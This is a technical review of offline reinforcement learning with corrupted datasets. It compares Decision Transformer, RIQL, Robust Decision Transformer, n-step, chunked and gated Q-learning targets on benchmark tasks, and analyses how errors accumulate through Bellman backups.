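False rewards allow a fairer comparison, because both methods learn from them. IQL averaged 74.7 on clean data in Tarasov and colleagues' results, so random false rewards seem to have lowered IQL's score by about a fifth and DT's not at all. Errors accumulating through the backup would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The clean scores come from a different study, which trained IQL for one million updates instead of three million, and IQL's Hopper score with false rewards had a standard deviation of 19. RIQL also scored 70.5 with the same false rewards, even though it uses a backup.

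DT also differs from IQL in taking a history of states as input, so it can partly make up for one false state with the states before it. Yang and colleagues attribute its good scores with false states to this. Another difference is that DT uses a transformer. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* reports that RIQL's scores improved considerably when its policy used a transformer and its value networks stayed the same, but the same change did not help UWMSG.

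In the benchmark, DT did worst when actions were corrupted. With random corruption of actions, it averaged 20.7, below BC's 25.7. DT is trained to predict the recorded actions and also takes them as input. But *Tackling Data Corruption* reports much higher DT scores for the same kind, rate and size of corruption on the full datasets: 59.0 instead of 10.3 on Walker2d and 63.2 instead of 15.5 on Hopper. The two studies may have used different settings for the transformer. If the later scores for corrupted actions were used, DT's average under random corruption would be about 54 instead of 46, and its gap to RIQL would shrink by more than half.

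Percentile BC would be a cleaner control than DT because it uses the rewards to choose runs but needs no backup, history or transformer. On the clean medium-replay datasets, Tarasov and colleagues' version, which imitates the top 10 per cent of runs, averaged 49.5, compared with 29.1 for ordinary BC. Training it with false rewards would show how much damage they do just by misranking whole runs.

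### The parts of Robust Decision Transformer

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* also introduces Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), which makes four changes to DT.

RDT predicts both the action and the reward that follows it, which gives the network something else to learn from when the recorded actions are corrupted. On its own, reward prediction helped with corrupted states and actions in some tasks but lowered scores when the rewards were corrupted.

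Embedding dropout protects against false inputs. DT first turns each return, state and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that the transformer can process. During training, RDT sets a random 10 or 20 per cent of these numbers to zero, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them. Removing whole states or raw coordinates worked less well. The researchers think this is because a corrupted run contains less redundant information, so the network can't easily fill the gaps.

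Gaussian weighted learning reduces the influence of records that the network predicts badly. If δ is the size of the prediction error, the record's weight in the loss is

w = exp(−β · δ²)

With β = 1, an error of 0.5 keeps 78 per cent of its weight and an error of 2 keeps less than 2 per cent. Under RIQL's Huber loss, a very large error still affects the critic as strongly as a moderately large one, but here it has almost no effect. The same formula gives almost no weight to a correct but unusual action, such as the one that takes the parcel robot up a rarely used ramp. On the Kitchen tasks, where β is 30, an error of 0.5 leaves a weight of only 0.0006.

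Iterative data correction changes the dataset itself. RDT tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and computes a z-score for each record:

z = (δ − μ) / σ

From the 50th of 100 training epochs, RDT uses the network's own predictions to replace actions whose z-scores exceed a threshold. It can also replace rewards this way and then recalculate the returns-to-go. In the experiments, it corrects only the kind of entry that the researchers corrupted, but someone with a faulty log may not know which kind is wrong.

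By the 50th epoch, between 80 and 90 per cent of the actions that this test flagged were false. That figure doesn't measure how many false actions the test missed. Most of the experiments use a threshold of 6, which no more than 1 in 37 records can exceed at once, whatever the distribution of errors, although 30 per cent of the records are false. Later passes could catch more as the spread of the errors shrinks. The condition printed in the paper also multiplies the threshold by σ, which would flag many more records when σ is below 1.

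Data correction removes part of DT's protection against feedback. Once RDT writes a predicted action into the dataset, that prediction becomes a training target. A wrongly predicted reward changes the labels of all earlier steps in its run, which the network then takes as input. This feedback is weaker than a Bellman backup's because a predicted reward covers only one step and doesn't include an estimate of later rewards.

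RDT doesn't correct states. Predicting them lowered scores on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks, possibly because a state has so many coordinates (60 in Kitchen, compared with 9 for an action). Correcting states with those predictions also lowered scores. RDT's performance fell markedly when a large share of the states was corrupted.

### Scores with little data

The main tests of RDT use small datasets, because the researchers found that corruption does more harm when data are scarce. They kept 10 per cent of the runs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, or 20,000 to 33,000 transitions each. For three Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball, they kept 1 per cent of the expert demonstrations. They kept all the data in three Kitchen datasets, which record a robot arm doing household tasks. They then corrupted 30 per cent of the states, actions or rewards.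 The next table gives the averages over all nine tasks, with four seeds per task.

| False entry | RIQL, random | DT, random | RDT, random | RIQL, adversarial | DT, adversarial | RDT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Action | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Reward | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Average | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

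The paper reports that RDT improves on DT by 29 per cent. It doesn't show the calculation, but pooling the random and adversarial averages gives this figure. DT averages 43.4 over both and RDT 56.1, a gain of nearly 13 points. More than half of the gain comes from the cases with false actions.

The gain is smaller with more data. On the full datasets for the three locomotion robots, under random corruption, RDT scored 53.3, 9 per cent higher than DT's 48.9. Tuning may also have contributed to the gain, since the researchers chose RDT's extra settings separately for each group of tasks and each kind of corruption. On Walker2d, the researchers report that RDT led at every corruption rate tested, including zero, so some of its advantage there may have little to do with corruption.

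Removing any one of dropout, weighting or correction lowered RDT's scores. When the researchers added these parts one at a time to a DT that also predicted rewards, weighting generally helped most, especially with false rewards. This fits the idea that robustness mainly depends on ignoring a corrupted minority of the data, with or without backups.

RIQL's low scores on the small datasets are harder to interpret. Under random corruption, it averaged slightly below BC's 31.1. Much of the gap between RIQL and DT comes from Adroit, where the data are expert demonstrations and plain imitation does well. On the door task with randomly corrupted states, for example, BC scored 75.7, RIQL 39.0 and DT 94.6.

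CQL scored almost zero on the same Adroit tasks, but corruption may not be the reason, since Tarasov and colleagues also got scores near zero from CQL on the complete, clean expert datasets for all three tasks.

In another test, the researchers kept only 2 per cent of the data from a half-trained policy on the three locomotion robots. RIQL averaged 35.1, DT 34.8 and RDT 42.0. A shortage of data is therefore not enough to make RIQL score lower than DT, and the quality of the recorded behaviour also matters.

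On the full medium-replay datasets, RIQL scored slightly higher than RDT with false actions (57.8 against 54.0) and false rewards (60.4 against 59.0). Its overall average was lower, at 47.0, because it scored only 22.7 with false states, against RDT's 46.9. In these whole-run datasets, one false state also corrupts the next-state entry of the preceding record, so it introduces two faults into RIQL's training data instead of the one in the 2023 benchmark. The researchers also trained RIQL for one million updates instead of the original three million, and they acknowledge that it may have needed more.

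### The missing learning curves

These final scores can't show whether a method without backups avoids the rise and collapse that led to the accumulation hypothesis. Yang and colleagues' learning curves accompany their main comparison, which leaves out DT. The only learning curve published for RDT's experiments is RIQL's, included to show that RIQL may not have finished learning on a full dataset.

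Recording DT's test scores throughout a long run on the benchmark data would fill this gap. If DT collapsed at about the same point as IQL, memorizing false records would be a more likely cause than the backup. If DT stayed level while IQL collapsed, the backup would be a more likely cause than before, though the differences in history and network could also explain the result. RDT's standard run lasts 100,000 updates, so it may end before a late collapse could begin.

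### Joining parts of different runs

Return labels make it difficult to stitch runs together as backups do, because they record what happened after an action, not what could have happened.

Suppose the parcel robot's log contains two runs from room A. In one, the robot turned left, reached a junction after 5 steps and then wandered for 15 more without delivering anything, for an undiscounted return of −20. In the other, it turned right and stopped at a charging point after 10 steps, for a return of −10. A third run began elsewhere, passed through the junction and reached the dock 3 steps later, so its label at the junction is 8.

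The best plan from room A is to turn left and then follow the third run, for a return of −5 + 8 = 3. Backups find this plan because they carry the value of 8 from the junction back to A. In DT's data, turning left from A has the label −20 and turning right has −10, so a user who asks for a high return will probably get a right turn.

DT can still find good routes if the log contains complete examples of them. Chen and colleagues trained it on random walks over a small graph, and it found shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible returns. On a graph that small, some random walks reach the goal quickly by luck. But if a route has 10 junctions with two equally likely exits each, only about one random run in a thousand takes the right exit every time. Bellman backups need only a record of the right exit at each junction, even if every record comes from a different run.

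AntMaze tests this ability because the useful parts of a route may be in different runs. On Yang and colleagues' corrupted data from four medium and large mazes, DT scored 0 in all 16 settings, while IQL averaged 19.4 and RIQL averaged 34.5.

Tarasov and colleagues found that DT also scored 0 on the clean versions of all four datasets, so corruption did not cause its zeros. In the two smallest mazes, where paths are shorter, it scored 57.0 and 51.8, close to BC's 55.3 and 47.3. The AntMaze results therefore show what DT loses by giving up the backup, but not how robust it is to corruption.

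IQL's scores on the same mazes offer some evidence about error accumulation. The next table compares Tarasov and colleagues' scores on clean data with Yang and colleagues' scores on corrupted data.

| Maze | IQL, clean | False actions | False next states | False rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-play | 65.8 | 63.5 | 32.7 | 12.4 |
| Medium-diverse | 73.8 | 65.6 | 35.5 | 8.3 |
| Large-play | 42.0 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
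| Large-diverse | 30.3 | 33.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

With false next states, IQL kept about half of its clean score in the medium mazes but less than a tenth in the large ones. False actions, which leave the computed Q targets correct, did far less damage in the large mazes. We would expect this pattern if target errors build up over a longer route.

A larger maze also weakens the reward signal, because the reward is discounted over longer paths. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.13 from 200 steps away and 0.02 from 400 steps away. An error of fixed size could therefore obscure this signal in a large maze even if errors don't accumulate. Measuring the value error at different distances from the goal would distinguish these explanations.

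A long delay between an action and its reward does not by itself make DT fail. Chen and colleagues report that DT outperformed value-based methods on Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key early in the episode to earn a reward at the end. The key pickup and the reward can appear in the same run, so the return label connects them directly instead of through a long chain of backups.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the difficulty of joining runs the "central limitation" of DT and covers two variants that address it. Elastic Decision Transformer adjusts how much history the model takes as input. With a shorter history, the robot's choice at the junction depends less on the poor run that brought it there.

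Q-learning Decision Transformer replaces recorded returns with labels based on learned Q-values. In the example, the left turn from room A could get a label near 3 instead of −20. But the Q-values come from Bellman backups, so false next states in the log could distort these labels just as they distort IQL's targets.

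## Shorter backup chains: multi-step and gated targets

Decision Transformer doesn't bootstrap at all, so it loses the ability to join parts of different runs. A critic that bootstraps less often can keep that ability while relying less on its own estimates.

### Adding up several rewards first

The n-step target adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) · r_{t+n−1} + γ^n · V(s_{t+n})

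With n = 1, this is the ordinary Q target. Carrying value back over H steps takes about H/n successive backups, so 10-step targets need 10 backups for a corridor of 100 steps. The limit on the accumulated error also falls, from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ^n) times the residual if all residuals have the same size and sign. At γ = 0.99 and n = 10, it falls from 100 to about 10.5 times the residual. This assumes that the residuals don't grow with n, although a target built from ten rewards usually varies more than one built from a single reward.

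A multi-step target can misjudge an action because it also counts the results of the actions that followed. Suppose that in one logged run, the parcel robot correctly drives forward, then wastes four steps in a side room. A five-step target for "forward" includes the detour, which makes a good action look poor. A one-step target instead uses the value of the state that "forward" led to, which can be learned from other runs in the log.

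### Residual error against bias

Xu and colleagues combine both effects in one formula. It uses the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's own choice. If the policy is close to optimal, no logged action has a clearly positive advantage, and poor actions have negative ones. Without discounting, the typical value error at the start of a chain is then roughly

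√( (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā² )

where L is the training loss of the n-step critic and Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets span.

The first term is the square-root law from the chain of states, with H/n residuals instead of H. The second term is the bias from poor actions. Each target spans n − 1 logged actions after the one whose value it estimates, which gives the factor 1 − 1/n. The losses from these actions all have the same sign, so they add up without canceling, and more data from the same controller doesn't reduce them.

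Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps and the training loss is 1 for every n. One in a hundred logged actions is a wrong turn that lowers the return by 3 points, so Ā = −0.03.

| n | Backups | Error from residuals | Bias from poor actions | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 29.7 | 29.9 |

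The two-step target is best here, but the choice depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong turn. With a 1-point penalty, the 100-step target has an error of only 10.4. With a 10-point penalty, even the two-step target raises the error to 54.8.

The bias reaches half its maximum at n = 2 and 90 per cent of it at n = 10. With a constant L, the formula therefore tends to favour either very short or very long targets, depending on the data. In practice, L can change with n. Xu and colleagues also describe the formula as schematic because it ignores interactions between residuals and bias.

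### One billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested n-step targets on four long tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In cube-octuple, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In puzzle-4x5 and puzzle-4x6, the arm presses buttons to solve the game Lights Out with 20 or 24 buttons. In humanoidmaze-giant, a humanoid walks through a large maze. Scripted controllers given random goals generated up to a billion transitions for each task.

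The base method, SAC+BC, adds a term to SAC that rewards staying close to the logged actions. The n-step version used n = 25 for the puzzles and n = 50 for the other tasks. The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four seeds. The maze results come from a checkpoint after one million updates, and the others come from the end of training, after about five million.

| Task | Target | 1 million transitions | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
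|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle-4x5 | One-step | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Puzzle-4x5 | n-step | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| Puzzle-4x6 | One-step | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Puzzle-4x6 | n-step | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| Humanoidmaze-giant | One-step | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Humanoidmaze-giant | n-step | 11 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Cube-octuple | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step version barely improved with a thousand times more data. The n-step version improved greatly on three tasks, but with only a million transitions it did worse than the one-step version on both puzzles.

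Park and colleagues also tried to improve the one-step version without changing its horizon. Networks with up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, and ten critics did no better than two. The same algorithms generally improved with more data on easier tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the scripted data themselves were not useless.

Training for 25 million updates helped the one-step version only in the humanoid maze, so slow learning may explain part of the gap there. By the earlier estimate of about 200 updates per step, carrying value back across a 4,000-step episode would take 800,000 updates with one-step targets and 16,000 with 50-step targets. After a million updates, the reward may have only just reached the start of the episode in the one-step critic.

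The evidence that accumulated errors caused the failures is indirect. Park and colleagues measured value errors against true values only on the combination lock. They also tuned the strength of the imitation term separately for each version, so n wasn't the only difference.

On cube-octuple, a shorter backup chain didn't help at all. A method that learned no values reached 27 per cent by splitting its policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing actions to reach it. This suggests that the policy can be too hard to learn on a long task, regardless of the critic. SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines such a split policy with n-step values for the intermediate goals. It scored 96 and 71 per cent on the two puzzles and 21 per cent on cube-octuple.

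None of these methods mastered all four tasks, and two-level methods reduce error accumulation without removing it. Methods based on n-step returns also assume that the logged behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. The tests were idealized too, because the agents received exact positions instead of camera images and were not evaluated on goals that might require generalizing beyond the data.

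### Scoring several actions as one

Action chunking avoids the bias of n-step targets by having the critic score a sequence of h actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action. The target is the sum of the h rewards that followed plus γ^h times the critic's estimate for the next chunk. In the detour example, the critic would lower the value of "forward, then into the side room" without lowering the value of "forward" followed by something better.

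The chain is h times shorter, but the robot must commit to h actions at once. If someone closes a door halfway through a chunk, the robot can't react until the chunk ends. The critic can also switch between logged runs only at chunk boundaries, which limits stitching.

Longer chunks also make it harder to choose an action. The OGBench humanoid takes 21 motor commands per step, so a chunk of eight steps contains 168 numbers. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Q-chunking, which uses such chunks, never succeeded in either humanoid maze.

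Song and colleagues use a chunk critic only as a guide. Their method, Chunk-Guided Q-Learning (CGQ), trains it alongside an ordinary one-step critic and adds a term to the one-step critic's loss:

one-step loss + β · (penalty for differing from the chunk critic)

The penalty is an expectile loss like IQL's. It pulls the one-step estimate up more strongly than down, because a critic limited to fixed sequences tends to underestimate the value of states where reacting improves returns. The policy still chooses one action at a time.

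Their bound extends the earlier result for backups with fresh noise of variance σ² in every round. If D is the chunk critic's error and the backup is linear, the expected squared error of the guided critic levels off at no more than

σ² / ((1+β)² − γ²) + β² · D² / (1+β−γ)²

The first term is the accumulated noise, and the second is the bias from an imperfect guide. The bound gives these values for γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and D = 7.

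| β | Accumulated noise | Bias from the guide | Square root of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 25.0 | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 40.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 48.0 | 7.0 |

In this example, where the two critics are about equally wrong, guidance lowers the bound by about 14 per cent. If one critic is much better than the other, combining them barely lowers the bound below the better critic's own error.

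The full bound has a third term for nonlinear backups. Song and colleagues guarantee an improvement over one-step learning if D times the curvature of the backup is below 2(1−γ)/(1+γ), which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In their experiments, the gains are larger than the bound suggests, but only on some tasks. The next table gives average success rates for one base algorithm, FQL, with each kind of critic.

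| Critic | Manipulation | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 38 | 49 |
| n-step | 35 | 24 |
| Chunked | 57 | 8 |
| One-step with chunk guidance (CGQ) | 76 | 35 |

N-step targets had opposite effects on different manipulation tasks, which the average doesn't show. They raised the success rate from 10 to 23 with three cubes but lowered it from 57 to 18 on a task with several kinds of object.

Song and colleagues report the navigation scores as negative results. They suggest that chunked policies are hard to learn for walking robots, so the chunk critic becomes unreliable and its errors spread to the one-step critic. CGQ's performance also depended strongly on β, which is hard to choose without a simulator.

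### A lock with mistakes in the log

Most of these tasks mix several difficulties, whereas the combination lock has known values and one kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues built datasets for it from windows of 64 transitions. For each state and action, they recorded 100 windows that begin with that action and take the correct action at every later step. They then replaced each of the 63 later actions with the wrong one at a rate of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 or 2.2 per cent. At the highest rate, only about a quarter of the windows contain no mistake.

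The 64-step targets worked well on clean data, but their value errors diverged when the data contained any mistakes. The mistakes didn't affect one-step targets, although their errors grew with the length of the lock.

One-step learning is unaffected because each recorded transition is accurate whatever the agent did afterwards. If the agent makes a mistake in state 51, the record that the correct action leads from state 50 to state 51 is still accurate.

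A 64-step target includes all the points lost to mistakes in its window. A wrong action at position i loses i + 1 points, so one mistake near the end of a 4,096-step lock lowers the target by about 4,000. After such a mistake, the window ends near the start of the lock, and the target bootstraps from a value that similar windows have already lowered.

A rough calculation, not a published result, shows how strong this feedback is. A critic that fitted the 64-step targets exactly would learn the value of an agent that makes mistakes at the logged rate. With mistakes in 0.2 per cent of later actions, such an agent needs on average just under 900 steps to open the 512-step lock and about 1.6 million to open the 4,096-step lock. On the longer lock, the estimate at the start would therefore approach −1.6 million instead of −4,096.

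The two-term formula predicts a bias of only about 16,500 in this case. It assumes that each window ends further along the chain, but a mistake in the lock sends the agent back to where the value error is greatest.

### Extending a target only through good actions

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, decides at each logged action whether the target should continue. It works backwards through a window of records and calculates

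Y_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) + γ · c_{t+1} · (Y_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}))

The first two terms are the one-step target. The rest is a correction from the following step, and the gate c, which is 0 or 1, switches it on or off.

Suppose the robot is three steps from the dock, where the correct value is 6.2 at γ = 0.9. The critic values the next state at 6 instead of 8, so the one-step target is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The next logged action is "forward", which the critic also values at 6, but the target for that action is 8. If the gate is open, the correction adds 0.9 × (8 − 6) = 1.8 and raises the target to 6.2. If the robot had turned into the side room, a closed gate would leave the target at 4.4, which is still too low but doesn't include the detour.

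HQL sets the gate by drawing N actions from a model of the logged behaviour. The gate opens if the critic's estimate for the logged action is at least as high as its highest estimate for those N. With every gate closed, HQL is ordinary one-step learning. Xu and colleagues say that opening every gate gives the plain multi-step target, but their printed formula also subtracts the critic's estimate of each later action's advantage. If that estimate is accurate, the subtraction already removes some of the bias.

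The rule has a basis in importance sampling, which weights a logged action by the ratio of its probability under the learned policy to its probability in the data. For a critic stored as a table, learning still ends at the correct values as long as the gate is between 0 and 1 and doesn't exceed this ratio. If the learned policy is the data policy reweighted by exp(τ · Q), the data policy's probability cancels out of the ratio. As τ grows, the largest permitted gate becomes the comparison that HQL uses.

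On the corrupted lock, HQL had lower value errors than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length. On six groups of OGBench tasks, its average success rate was 74 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for 8-step targets, the best of the simpler alternatives. A version with the same 16-step windows but no gate did worst on average, so the windows alone don't explain the gain.

These scores were measured after a million offline updates and another million online steps. After offline training alone, HQL averaged 40 per cent. In the giant ant maze, its success rate rose from 1 per cent before online training to 87 per cent afterwards. Comparing these scores therefore gives weak evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

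Experiments with a version of HQL that scores chunks of 25 actions provide another check on the bias term. On eight tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, this version averaged 82 per cent after online training, compared with 53 per cent for 100-step targets and 46 per cent for 200-step targets. The 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step targets on seven of the eight tasks, as the formula predicts when the logged actions are poor. However, Xu and colleagues ran each method with only one seed.

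### Why most targets stay short

In the main OGBench experiments, 77 per cent of HQL's targets were ordinary one-step targets, 17 per cent covered two steps, and 6 per cent covered three or more. No target used more than six of the 16 available steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that HQL helps by choosing which targets to extend, not by making them long.

The setting N = 4 largely determines these numbers. If the model imitates the data well, the logged action and the four proposals come from the same distribution and are equally likely to rank highest, so about one logged action in five passes the gate whatever the critic's values are. If each action passes independently with a probability of 23 per cent, 77 per cent of targets stop after one step, about 18 per cent cover two and about 5 per cent cover more.

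The average target therefore covers only about 1.3 steps. According to the two-term formula, shortening every part of the chain by that factor would reduce the residual error by about 12 per cent, which seems too little to explain HQL's lead. Targets might extend further on the best runs, where accurate critic values matter most. Measuring trace lengths separately for successful and unsuccessful runs would test this.

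Larger values of N made HQL more like one-step learning and lowered its average success rate, from 60 per cent at N = 4 to 46 per cent at N = 16. This test also changed the number of actions the policy chose from, so the gate may not have caused the whole decline.

### Poor actions and false records

In the lock experiment, "corruption" means poor actions that the log records accurately, including the agent's return to the start after a wrong action, whereas in the 2023 benchmark it means that the record is false.

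Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) also call random actions corruption in *Drift Q-Learning*. They changed the data-collection rule so that 20 to 40 per cent of the actions were random, which suggests that the robot actually carried them out. Their method, DriftQL, trains an ordinary one-step critic and changes only the policy. For each state, the policy generates several candidate actions. Training pulls these towards the logged action, pushes them away from one another so that they don't all become the same, and moves them towards higher Q-values.

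On a task with one cube, DriftQL had the highest success rate at every level of corruption. In a large ant maze, another method did better at the lower levels, and DriftQL led only at 40 per cent. Because DriftQL uses a standard critic, these results provide little evidence about how backups accumulate errors. In a separate test on clean data from the ant maze, giving too little weight to staying near the logged actions caused a late collapse, another example of collapse without corruption.

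A false reward directly changes one target under one-step learning but up to n targets under n-step learning, because each n-step target includes the rewards from n consecutive steps.

The earlier example with noisy rewards, in which 30 per cent of the rewards were false, shows what follows.

| n | Targets with only true rewards | Noise in one target | Accumulated noise far from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
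| 1 | 70% | 9.5 | 67 |
| 2 | 49% | 13 | 67 |
| 5 | 17% | 21 | 67 |
| 10 | 3% | 29 | 67 |

The accumulated reward noise is the same for every n, because each reward still counts once on the way to the end of the trajectory. Fewer backups reduce the critic's fitting and bootstrapping errors, but not the errors already in the rewards. Long targets could also weaken RIQL's protection, because the Huber loss works best when most targets for an action are correct. At this rate of corruption, most targets are no longer correct once n reaches 2.

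False next states should do less harm as n grows. An n-step target uses only the next state at the end of its window, so false ones earlier in the window don't affect it. The chance that the target bootstraps from a false state stays at 30 per cent, but bootstrapping happens once every n steps instead of at every step. If false next states lower the bootstrapped values by 1 point on average, the accumulated error at γ = 0.99 is 99 with one-step targets and about 9.5 with 10-step targets.

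That advantage requires having the records in their original order, which would also allow the simple repair from neighbouring records described earlier. Longer targets would be more useful when the fault also damages the states, because the repair would then be unreliable.

Chunking and gating are also vulnerable to false actions. If 30 per cent of the recorded actions are false, only 17 per cent of five-action chunks are entirely correct. A false reward, such as a wrongly logged delivery, raises the critic's value for that action and makes HQL's gate more likely to open there. Xu and colleagues list the gate's reliance on the critic's ranking as a limitation even when the data are accurate.

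None of these predictions has direct experimental support from Xu, Park, Song, Houssaini and their colleagues, who did not train n-step critics on false rewards or false next states. The 2023 benchmark can't be used to test them in its published form, because it treats records as separate items and n-step targets need sequences.

Training IQL with one-step and 10-step targets on ordered Hopper data with false next states would test whether errors build up through the chain of backups. If they do, the 10-step version should collapse later or less severely. The same comparison on clean data would show how much the poor actions in the log harm training with 10-step targets.
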